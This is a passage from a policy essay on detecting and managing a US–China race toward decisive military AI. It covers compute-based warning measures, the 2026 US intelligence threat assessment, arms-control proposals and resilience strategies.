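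Pruet and colleagues propose two national measures that would be more useful than a count of chips. *National Inference Compute* is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. *Compute Mobilization Latency* is the time between when a government decides to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and when that capacity is ready. In a hypothetical example, one country has a million chips spread among many companies and would need nine months to redirect half of them. Its rival has only 400,000 but could redirect most of them in two weeks, which would give much less warning.

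Like breakout time, both measures provide little evidence of intent. They would also need constant revision. If better algorithms each year halved the number of chips a project needs, one that requires 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years. The data centre would be easier to hide, and more states could afford one. Tracking computing power is therefore most useful for ruling out states that have far too little of it, provided the estimate of how much they need is up to date.

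### What American intelligence says about China

In their annual threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, the US intelligence agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", noted that it is already being used in combat, and named China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). They put AI alongside quantum computing in a section on technological challenges (Wang, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, 2026).

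China could be the most capable competitor without having decided to seek a decisive weapon or being close to having one. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) presents the assessment as the view of all the agencies. But public assessments like this give conclusions and leave out most of the intelligence behind them, so outsiders can only compare the conclusions with what is known from other sources.

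That public evidence supports the ranking reasonably well. DeepSeek's R1 competed with leading American models, and the Zhousidun dataset suggests interest in a specific military use. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have adapted Meta's Llama, and Anthropic found three military projects in China among its users' requests. But the military cases concern ordinary tasks such as recognizing ships, intercepting torpedoes and planning attacks on air defences. Any large army that is modernizing would be expected to work on these tasks, so the cases hardly raise the probability of an attempt to gain a weapon that nobody can counter.

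Defense One also observes that the agencies increasingly discuss AI in strategic as well as technical terms. Treating that change as a sign of what China is doing would be risky. American officials have become much more interested in AI for their own reasons, including its use by US forces, and their language would probably have changed even if China's plans had stayed the same.

Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and think any lead would be too short and uncertain to justify dramatic action. If they are right, China could remain "the most capable competitor" for many years without the feared event happening. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two countries are probably only months apart now, but argue that an intelligence recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming lead. Measuring the present gap can't settle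 this disagreement, which is about how quickly the gap could grow.

### Making the signs clearer, or needing them less

Some strategists would rather create clearer signs of military AI than interpret the existing ones. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and often run on the same systems, so an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government customers and avoid being shut out of markets.

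Such marks would help outsiders follow ordinary military adoption, but they would help much less against a state planning a surprise, which would leave its systems unmarked. Finding those systems would still require inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI could carry these out without exposing secrets, but Arnold objects that the necessary tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

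Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states must guess at one another's progress, and that a faster, more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies in his chapter that racing already leads companies to neglect safety and security. For forecasters, a faster race would shorten the period of guesswork but leave less time between each sign and the event.

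A state could also rely less on warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI resilient enough to discourage attacks on it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Neither approach makes a secret project easier to find, but a government that expects to survive a rival's temporary lead can wait for better evidence rather than attack because of a half-finished data centre, as it might if it expected to lose everything.
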